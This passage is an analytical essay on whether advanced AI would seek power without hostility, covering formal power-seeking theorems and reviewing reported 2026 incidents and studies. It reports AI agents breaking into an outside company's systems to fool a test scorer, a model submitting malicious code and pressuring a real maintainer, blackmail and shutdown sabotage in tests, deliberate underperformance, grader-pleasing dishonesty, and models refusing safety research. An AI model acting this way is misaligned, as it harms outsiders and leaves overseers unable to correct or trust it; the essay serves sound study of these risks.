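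Thorstad sets out a six-premise version of the argument by Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who replied to Hanson, and none of the premises mentions hatred. The premises are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; there will be strong incentives to do so; agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use; some of these faulty agents will seek power over humans; this will grow until humanity has lost all power; and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Any of these premises could be false. Someone who gave each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of all six at about 26%. That would still be alarming, but the catastrophe would be far from inevitable.

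### Counting outcomes

Pinker and LeCun suspected that people find this reasoning persuasive only because they project human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) cite that suspicion in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* and respond with mathematics. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model made up of states, actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number for how desirable it is given the agent's goal. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

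A small example shows the idea. An agent can let itself be switched off, which leads to one permanent outcome. Or it can stay on and then choose among three permanent outcomes: sorting books, watering plants or counting sand. Nobody knows the agent's goal, so we draw a reward for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the numbers between 0 and 1. Ties have zero probability, and nothing favours any outcome over the others, so each has a one in four chance of getting the highest reward. The best outcome therefore lies behind staying on three times in four. If staying on leads to *n* outcomes instead of three, the probability is

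*P*(staying on is best) = *n* / (*n* + 1).

With nine outcomes this is 90%, and with 99 it is 99%. No term in the formula stands for anger, fear or ill will.

Turner and colleagues prove their theorem for much more complicated environments, and they shuffle the rewards instead of drawing them at random. Suppose the four rewards are 10, 5, 3 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes, and 18 of these give the 10 to an outcome reachable by staying on. In general, if one set of lasting outcomes contains a copy of another set, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, but the theorem guarantees this for only half of the shuffles, leaving ties aside. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) strengthened the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek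 Power*. If the larger set contains *n* copies of the smaller one, at least *n* times as many shuffles favour the larger set as favour the smaller one, which gives the fraction in the formula.

The 2019 paper illustrates the result with *Pac-Man*. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game is stuck on one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities. Most reward functions therefore make it best to avoid the ghost, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score.

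"Power" here means roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state that offers a free choice between two permanent outcomes has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such random numbers averages 2/3. A robot gains power in this sense by entering a room with more doors, even if nobody else exists. The two-button example also has no humans in it, so it cannot show that staying on would hurt them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek power tend to take it away from others.

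### When the count fails

Small changes to the example give very different answers. Rewards in this table are spread evenly between 0 and 1 unless otherwise noted.

| Change to the example | How often the agent stays on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | The best of four equally placed outcomes is usually one of the three |
| The reward for being off is drawn from 0 to 2 | 3/8 | Half the time it is above 1, which nothing can beat |
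| Someone else picks one of the three outcomes at random | 1/2 | The agent compares being off with an average of the three |
| The agent cares only about the next moment | 1/2 | It compares one moment off with one moment on |
| The agent accepts shutdown if its reward is above 1/2 | At most 1/2 | Being off is good enough half the time |
| The agent always accepts shutdown | 0 | Its rewards make no difference |

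The second row shows what happens when goals are not drawn evenly. Developers don't pick goals at random, and they can train an AI to value complying with shutdown. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking. Developers also want an AI to finish its work, and nearly every useful job requires it to stay on until the work is done. Their choices could therefore make resistance to shutdown more or less likely than an even draw would.

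The third row shows that the value of staying on depends on how much control the agent has. In the original example, staying on is valuable because the agent then gets the outcome it likes best. If its operators decided what happened next without regard to its goals, staying on would be no better than a gamble. The model assumes that the agent is already quite capable.

The result also holds for agents that aren't perfect maximizers. Turner and Tadepalli prove that a decision-maker only has to be "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Even an agent that picks one of the four final outcomes at random will stay on three times in four. The result doesn't apply to an agent that accepts shutdown whatever its settings, because that agent isn't retargetable.

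Turner and Tadepalli also argue that better training methods tend to produce more retargetable agents. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so no change to its rewards could send it to fetch treasure elsewhere. A later method, Go-Explore, could explore far more of the game, so changing the rewards could send it to many more places. They speculate that, if this pattern is general, the abilities that make an agent useful for many jobs also make the counting argument apply to it.

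Applying any of this to a trained language model is a further step. Turner himself has stressed that training a model with rewards doesn't guarantee that the finished model will pursue reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the theorems as proof of power-seeking under their assumptions, but calls it an open question whether today's most advanced models represent shutdown as a loss.

### Does the argument depend on AI psychology?

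Some people who worry about AI think the argument for danger needs no assumptions about AI minds. Turner disputes this in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. He is responding to Zack Davis, who called instrumental convergence a fact about reality and the space of possible plans, and to Rob Bensinger, who gave a more detailed version of that claim in 2023.

Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn, from all the plans that would achieve some superhumanly difficult feat, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a whole human brain. He thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, because most ways of doing something so difficult involve gaining enormous power or resources. Nobody wrote the plan, so it doesn't reflect anyone's hostility. If Bensinger were right that the danger lies in the task itself, it would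 not matter whether people misjudge AI minds.

Turner first distinguishes instrumental convergence from what he calls success-conditioned convergence. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an AI reason to do similar things, such as seek power. Success-conditioned convergence is the claim that most plans that achieve some hard goal are dangerous. Bensinger is making the second claim, so even if he is right, he has not shown that most goals lead to power-seeking.

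Turner then argues that both claims require assumptions about an AI's psychology, by which he means how it makes decisions. Suppose the best plan for creating the brain emulation has a 90% chance of success but would kill people, while the best safe plan has a 70% chance. Turner calls this loss of 20 percentage points the alignment tax. Physics, engineering and the state of the world determine how large the tax is, but whether the AI accepts it depends on the AI's psychology. An AI that considers only the chance of success will choose the deadly plan, while one that refuses to kill will choose the safe plan and fail more often.

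Drawing plans at random doesn't avoid the problem, because a random draw is also a way of choosing. An AI that is averse to lying will choose differently from one that hates people, and neither one's choices are likely to resemble a random draw that favours short plans. Turner says he is not arguing that AI is safe. If every way of completing a task were harmful, the AI's psychology would make no difference, and the only safe option would be not to attempt it.

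One commenter replied that Bensinger's claim could still be a good first explanation of the danger. Someone who closes a door between two containers of gas will not trap nearly all the gas on one side, because hardly any arrangements of the particles look like that. In principle, a device could do it by tracking every particle and opening the door at the right moments, but we can explain the person's failure without mentioning the device. Similarly, if most programs that achieve the feat would kill everyone, that may explain why a particular one does, even though safe programs exist. The commenter wasn't sure that AI resembles the gas, and neither side had shown whether it does.

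One weakness of the comparison is that nobody sorts the particles, whereas developers test AI systems and reject many that behave badly. But developers also reject systems that fail at their tasks, so this selection could favour ruthless plans if the tests miss the harm. Turner allows for a weaker claim along these lines, that training an AI hard for success might by default produce one that picks dangerous plans.

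The argument doesn't require AI to be hostile, but it still makes an assumption about AI minds, which is that an AI would give people's interests too little weight when they got in the way of its task. Outgroup suspicion could distort how people judge that assumption. Someone who thinks of AI as cold may assume it would never choose a safer plan that was less likely to succeed, while someone who has grown fond of a chatbot may assume it would. To find out who is right, researchers would have to observe what AI systems do when they face that choice.

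### How much power would an AI want?

Several philosophers accept that power is useful but doubt that this leads to catastrophe. Thorstad separates three claims: power would help many agents achieve their goals; many agents will pursue power; and many agents will pursue it so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Only the third would support the prediction of catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the first two. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

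In a Quanta Magazine essay, Melanie Mitchell makes a smaller version of the same objection, using the example of a person sent for coffee. She was replying to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who had said that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will realize that it must survive to achieve its goals. The example partly supports him. Someone fetching coffee takes money and looks both ways before crossing the road, and a collision would matter to them even if they cared only about the coffee. But they don't seize the café, and Mitchell is right that accepting the small precautions doesn't commit anyone to predicting that they would.

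What else an AI values determines whether it would stop where a person would. Thorstad thinks the examples of AI systems with badly wrong goals are too simple to support fears of catastrophe. In one, an agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head. Language models have learned a great deal about human morality. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it said it would not and explained why this would be wrong.

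This is good evidence against the old picture of an AI that misunderstands every request like a literal-minded genie. It is weaker evidence about what an AI would do, because understanding what people want is different from wanting it, as Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and motivation implies. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal. But the thesis is only about which combinations are possible, not which ones training is likely to produce.

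The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon attack the argument at this point in a 2022 paper, which Swoboda and colleagues name as one of the few scholarly works to oppose the case for existential risk. They think the case uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that an AI could overpower humanity assumes very general intelligence, but the claim that it would never question a foolish goal assumes only a narrow skill at finding means to an end. They ask why an AI with intelligence general enough to take over the world couldn't also reflect on whether its goal was worth pursuing.

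Bostrom partly anticipated this objection. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and he argues that an agent could excel at all three while lacking whatever it takes to grasp moral truths. An AI might also reflect on its goal and keep it, since it would judge the goal by the values it already has. Müller and Cannon's objection still has force against anyone who assumes that an AI will match or exceed humans at every kind of thinking except thinking about what to value.

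Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that a father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always try to get more. Svarc says that predicting humanity's destruction requires the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power would be an AI's best option, all things considered, even if doing so destroyed humanity. He adds that states have conflicting goals and plenty of ambition, yet they don't generally wipe one another out.

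Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose paper Svarc was criticizing, sympathize with both points but don't think states are a reassuring comparison. States hold back partly because their rivals can hurt them, and humans may have no way to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They are also considering thousands of years, in which states might cause an extinction after all. But they defend a smaller claim than the one Svarc attacks. For their purposes, instrumental convergence only has to lower the chance that powerful AI will have safe goals by a few percentage points. This reply is reasonable, but it retreats considerably from the idea that almost any advanced AI would try to take over.

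Dmitri Gallow questions whether the theory predicts even the milder kinds of power-seeking. In his draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, he imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent about whose goals we know nothing. He finds that if Sia's desires are random, rationality pushes her towards keeping those desires and towards choices that leave her more choices later, but not towards survival or gathering resources in general. This may be because surviving is not especially valuable to an agent that can't choose what happens afterwards (see the third row of the table above). Cappelen and colleagues accept that some of the traditional arguments may fail if we are totally ignorant of an AI's goals. But developers know something about those goals, and an AI with a long list of jobs to finish has a clearer reason to keep running than Sia does.

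Nathaniel Sharadin objects to the idea that survival "promotes" almost any goal. That idea depends on what promoting a goal involves, and he argues that the leading philosophical accounts don't support the frightening conclusions. Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic and sees some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals. But he thinks we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. A library card and a fishing licence, for example, each open up possibilities that the other doesn't. He thinks the theory predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal. If so, the theory is less informative about the limited systems that people can safely study.

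### Two states that only want to be safe

Cappelen and colleagues suggest that the way people treat AIs could make power-seeking more dangerous. If humans constantly destroyed AIs and replaced them with better models, took the products of their work and frustrated most of their goals, an AI that wanted to preserve itself would have more reason to do something drastic, even if neither side hated the other.

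Something similar happens between countries. States that arm for protection make their neighbours feel less safe. The neighbours arm in response, which seems to confirm the original fear. The political scientist John Herz named this the "security dilemma" in 1950. Tanks bought for defence can also be used to invade, and a government can't directly observe its rival's intentions.

Suppose two states value only their own safety. The table gives one state's score for each combination of choices, and the other state's scores follow the same pattern.

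| | The other state stays unarmed | The other state arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay unarmed** | 4 | 0 |
| **Arm** | 3 | 2 |

Each state does best when both stay unarmed, which scores 4. Being the only one armed scores 3, so neither wants to conquer the other. But being unarmed next to an armed neighbour scores 0, and if both arm, each scores 2. If *p* is the probability that the other state will arm, staying unarmed scores 4(1 − *p*) on average, and arming scores 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*. Arming is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/3. Two peaceful states can therefore end up armed against each other because each thought there was a 40% chance that the other would arm.

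An AI and its operators could fall into the same trap. The operators aren't sure the AI is safe, so they prepare to replace it. The AI has unfinished work and expects to be replaced, so it hides what it is doing. The operators discover this and tighten their controls, which gives the AI more to hide. An observer who saw only the last few steps might well conclude that the two were enemies.

The comparison with rival states has limits. Developers can try to train an AI not to mind being replaced, which a state can't do with a rival, and such an AI would have no reason to defend itself. Developers can also inspect and test an AI much more thoroughly than most governments can inspect a rival. And good operators keep the ability to switch a system off even when they trust it, just as factories fit emergency stops to ordinary machines.

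Mistaken suspicion could still do damage. In the example, a government that puts the chance of its neighbour arming at 20% will stay unarmed. If prejudice raises that estimate to 40%, the government will arm, although nothing about the neighbour has changed. The neighbour will then have a real reason to be afraid. Mistaken trust can do damage too, because a government that stays unarmed while its neighbour arms scores 0.

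## What motives AI systems have shown in tests and incidents

According to the argument for danger without hostility, trouble arises when an AI must choose between succeeding at a task and respecting people's interests. AI agents have now faced that choice with real people's interests at stake. During tests in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and an Anthropic model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software. Their written reasoning was mostly about finishing a task or getting a good score. Other models have told researchers that AI should enslave humans, but usually after the researchers had trained them on bad examples.

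### Breaking in to learn how the test was marked

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to capture a secret string, called a flag, by using one particular flaw in a target program. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the assigned flaw, so many agents were working on an impossible task.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were using a store of software packages as a message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

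Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had found its flag by the wrong route. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, hoping it held records showing how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts, and the calculated flags would have earned full marks.

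The investigators had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting the scorer's code or information about it, 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. No label involved a wish to harm anyone. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. But the agents' actions fit the labels. A leading coordinator seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after finding no connection between the company and the test. Another agent could have deleted some of the company's machines but chose not to on ethical grounds and kept looking for information.

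Many agents knew that the attack was out of bounds. One noted this in its reasoning, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a few considered telling a human, and none did. This closely fits the claim that AI systems can be dangerous without being hostile, although the damage was far smaller than the catastrophes that worry researchers.

The agents did not behave as if they had a survival instinct. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their runs, so that others could learn how to cheat. One that still had a very large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is consistent with instrumental convergence, because an agent that can no longer succeed has little reason to keep running. Other agents helped when they had nothing to gain, and described this as altruism.

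That loyalty is relevant to the complaint that people wrongly imagine AIs as a single side. Over 90% of the 533 agents on the board at the height of the attack joined in, and they often wrote about helping the "collective". According to one researcher, OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have been acting out of habit. The agents also had conflicts, and they began signing their messages cryptographically after problems with impersonation. They did not treat humans as the enemy just because they sided with each other. They mostly tried to deceive automated checks, and one agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it thought this would be manipulative.

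### The maintainer that Mythos 5 called a persona

In the other incident, which looks worse, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

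In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". If it really believed they were characters in the exercise, the attack was closer to an accident than a crime. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they let the model continue in a simulation and separately asked it about the maintainer.

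After the team added about four facts about who would get hurt, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After 16 such additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 could state the facts correctly when asked, so confusion explains this much less well than it explained Gemini's failure to shut down. Malice is also a poor explanation, because the model kept finding reasons to think that the maintainer was not real, which a model that wanted to hurt someone would not need. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though a human programmer who used such an assistant would also have one. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion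 that would let the model carry on.

They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, but they admit that this is hard to establish and that they know little about how Anthropic trained the model. The model may instead have learned to write justifications that would satisfy a monitor. In either case, the model gave the maintainer's interests very little weight.

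The team also put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, to see how often they would try to deliver an attack on an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver the attack | Main reason in its reasoning for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
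| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attacked, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might behave differently if attacking were easier. The low rates for newer Claude models may reflect better motives or just a better ability to recognise tests. Those models often suspected that someone was testing whether they reliably act as intended, whereas Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its results were fake, so it may not have thought that anyone was at risk.

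Attacks of this severity seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four comparable incidents, not counting AISI's. In all four, Claude gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests, after testers had told it that it had no internet access. The search looked for signs of internet access, so it would have missed other kinds of harm.

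Agents can also overstep during ordinary errands. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes an Australian case in which a user asked an agent to book a place in an early-morning gym class. The agent broke into the gym's system and cancelled someone else's booking, which was in the way. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie-like behavior" because the user gets what they wished for, but not in the way they expected.

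### Working for the marks

An agent that is trying to finish its task and an agent that is trying to get a good mark usually behave alike, because graders usually reward finished tasks. To tell them apart, researchers have to set up tests in which the grader rewards something the user or developer doesn't want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, to give them different beliefs. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. Both copies then did a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

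The team used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. With an early version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finished tasks broke its promise 40% of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty did so 24% of the time. With a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

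This is better evidence of motive than a transcript, because the copies differed only in what they had learned from the documents about the wishes of the grader and other people. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. The trend was weaker on some other tasks, and OpenAI's released version of o3, which did have safety training, may behave differently.

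A model that acts to get its grader's approval doesn't need any attitude to humans. It will keep or break a promise depending on what it thinks the grader wants, so its good behaviour is unreliable when nobody is grading. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model could seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself, and their method can't distinguish these cases. A model with a hostile final goal might also please its grader until it was strong enough to stop, so these results don't rule out hidden hostility, although they provide no evidence of it.

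### Did the prompts supply the goal?

Before these incidents, the debate centred on staged tests from 2024 and 2025. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave models a goal and strongly urged them to pursue it. When the models then found evidence that their developers wanted something else, several lied or tried to disable oversight.

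Critics replied that the models were following instructions in the prompt. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compared research on AI scheming to the work of 1970s researchers who claimed to have taught language to apes. They argued that researchers in both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, used too few controls and were too ready to describe behaviour in mental terms.

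In later versions of the tests, Meinke and colleagues stopped urging models to pursue the goal, and scheming became rare but didn't disappear. They also saw Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately do badly on a test to remain helpful, a goal it had acquired in training.

Anthropic's blackmail test put models in charge of email at a fictional company, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues reported that many models threatened with replacement resorted to blackmail even when nothing in their instructions conflicted with the company's plans. With neither a conflict nor a threat, they almost never did. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that placing the secret so close to the threat might have prompted the models to use it.

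The shutdown tests gave models only a list of maths problems, and critics objected that the instructions were ambiguous. Google DeepMind's team showed that clearer wording made Gemini comply. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research then tested more prompts and models in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Clearer instructions reduced resistance, but some models still sabotaged the shutdown. Resistance also tended to rise when the prompt said that the model would never run again, whereas Gemini in DeepMind's test complied even when it would be wiped. A preference for survival may therefore exist only in some models, or only under some wordings.

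The critics were right that prompts explain much of the behavior in these tests. But even with less prompting, the models still tried to avoid replacement or finish their work, and they acted against their targets because those targets were in the way. The 2026 incidents are stronger evidence against the criticism than any reworded test could be. Nobody prompted OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and the agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw.

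A model that was generally hostile to its makers should also take easier opportunities to harm them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed case of sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to work on the research.

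### Models that voice ill will

The best evidence for the hostile-motive claim is a side effect of training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives a user code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

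The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but in examples where the user had asked for it for a security class. That model did not become misaligned, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. The misaligned model seems to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would secretly give people flawed code, and then to have answered other questions as that assistant would.

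Researchers have since found signs of such a character inside the network. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a pattern of internal activity, called a persona feature, that accompanies misaligned answers. The feature was already active when 5% of the training data was incorrect, but tests found no misaligned answers until that share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) attributes the side effect to the way training adjusts the model to fit its examples as well as possible. The model becomes a "bad persona" if that is the easiest way to fit them.

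A little further training can suppress the misaligned character. In the persona study, 35 steps of training on correct health advice left only 0.5% of answers misaligned. But this may hide the problem without solving it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless answers, and it then passed the standard test almost perfectly. When they added an instruction that resembled the original coding data, the misalignment returned on two of the eight questions.

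Removing obviously bad training examples may not be enough to keep a model from becoming misaligned. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned. Claude could test its data against the screen, and it succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by writing fiction and role-play. The experiment shows that harmless-looking data can cause misalignment, but it did not measure how often ordinary data does.

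This evidence makes the claim of hostile motives harder to dismiss. A few thousand training examples were enough to make these models talk about dominating people, although Pinker and LeCun expected AI to lack a drive for dominance because it never evolved.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as "coherent, goal-directed misbehavior", but tests for it with 56 open-ended questions. A model's answers can't show that it would pursue a goal over days of work, as the Hugging Face agents did. And a model that calls for human enslavement in one answer and gives ordinary advice in the next does not seem to have a stable aim.

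If such a model acted as a villain reliably enough for that to predict its behaviour, it would have a hostile motive in the sense used here, even if it was only playing a role and didn't really want anything. The harm to its victims would be the same. Nobody has yet shown that emergently misaligned models are that reliable.

These models are relevant even though researchers made them misaligned on purpose, because something similar can happen by accident. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). The model then misbehaved in other ways, including by sabotaging safety research. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared, as if the model no longer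 treated its cheating as evidence about its own character. A model that starts out seeking reward could therefore develop ill will during training.

### Do stories about evil AI make AI worse?

If models learn characters from text, they may learn from the many stories in which AI turns on its makers. Researchers have tested this by controlling the text models are trained on.

Hu and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), trained models on invented documents that discussed whether Claude cheats on its training tasks. The documents contained no demonstrations of cheating, but models trained on documents saying that Claude often cheats became more inclined to cheat. Ordinary training afterwards removed the most severe behaviour.

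For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues trained several small language models from scratch and varied how much of the training text described AI behaving well or badly. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far fewer than leading models have, and the researchers wrote the extra documents for the experiment, so the result can't show how much stories such as *The Terminator* have contributed to the behaviour of any current product.

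Because of this effect, fiction about AI may influence how AI systems behave as well as what people believe about them. A film about murderous robots distorts a viewer's beliefs, but if the script and thousands of discussions of it end up in training data, they could make those beliefs slightly more accurate. Human suspicion of AI would then have helped produce some of the behaviour that people suspected. The same experiments suggest a remedy, since training on stories about trustworthy AI also seems to improve behaviour.

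### Amodei's argument about personas

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws on this kind of evidence in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He disagrees that training will inevitably produce an AI that seeks power as a means to its goals. He thinks this argument wrongly assumes an AI that coldly and consistently pursues one narrow goal. In his view, models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations, or personas, from the text they learn from, and later training selects among them.

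Amodei thinks this creates its own dangers. A model might imitate stories about AI rebellion, or take a moral idea to an extreme, for example by deciding that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals. It might become paranoid or violent in the way a disturbed person does, or conclude that it is playing a game in which it has to defeat everyone else. He thinks models are unpredictable enough that developers should take these outcomes seriously, though he doesn't think any of them is inevitable.

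Some of these possibilities involve real ill will, so the argument is a more credible basis for the hostile-motive claim than films are. It also weakens the charge that the claim is mere projection.

One objection is that the argument for power-seeking doesn't need a single-minded AI. An agent with many goals can still find that controlling a server would help with its current one. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had ethical scruples and concern for their peers, but most of them joined in anyway, and none needed to imagine itself as a rebel. Serious incidents recorded in 2026 have come more often from ordinary task pursuit than from AIs imagining themselves as rebels. Amodei could answer that the Hugging Face agents were hardly cold calculators either, since they showed excitement and talked of altruism.

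A different objection is that personas may matter less in future systems, and the pursuit of high scores may matter more, as developers give models more training on tasks. Most of a model's humanlike characters come from its early training on text. In o3's training run, however, what the grader would reward gained influence as training on tasks continued, and future systems may follow the same pattern if o3's run is typical. But MacDiarmid's team found that training on tasks can also bring out a bad persona, so the effects of personas and score-seeking are not entirely separate.

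Personas may also be the easier problem to fix, because researchers have changed them with small amounts of data or a single sentence of explanation. But tests cannot reliably show that a bad persona is gone. The misaligned GPT-4o passed its test, then behaved badly again when the prompt changed.

### How far to trust a model's stated reasons

Much of this evidence comes from what models write, either in answer to questions or in their reasoning before they act. Their answers to questions have been a poor guide to how they act. In one experiment, Mythos 5 wrote that an attack would harm a real person but still carried it out. Five other models in the experiment often took actions they had described as harmful.

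Written reasoning is more useful but incomplete. When models continued the attack on the maintainer, 11% to 57% of their transcripts, depending on the model, mentioned possible harm to real people. The other transcripts don't show whether the model failed to consider the harm or considered it without writing it down. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts, but their final actions catered to it in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic study of Claude Opus 4.8, which found internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned one.

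A model can also appear to have a good motive when its actual motive is different. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward it for doing so. Someone who saw only the decision would have concluded that the model cared about users.

Reasoning that makes a model look bad is more credible, though not automatically true. The Hugging Face agents wrote openly about faking their transcripts and seemed not to care about disguising their thoughts, so they were probably not writing for the investigators. A misaligned model that says it wants to enslave humans also makes itself look bad, but it may just be imitating a villain. People inclined to assume the worst motive may accept this confession immediately, while dismissing Mythos 5's claim that it thought its target was simulated. Both statements need the same test of whether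 the stated reason predicts what the model does when circumstances change.

Researchers have tested for several motives by changing one thing at a time. When they changed what o3 believed about its grader, its honesty changed too. When they gave Mythos 5 better evidence that its victim was real, it continued to attack, so its stated excuse that the victim wasn't real cannot have been the main cause. A similar test for hostility would offer a model two equally easy ways to finish a task, one of which hurts somebody. A hostile model would have a reason to prefer the harmful way, but a model that cared only about the task would not. In the 2026 incidents, the harmful route always looked useful to the agents. This shows that some models will harm people to get something done, but not whether any would harm people when it served no other purpose.

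## When a belief's psychological origin counts against it

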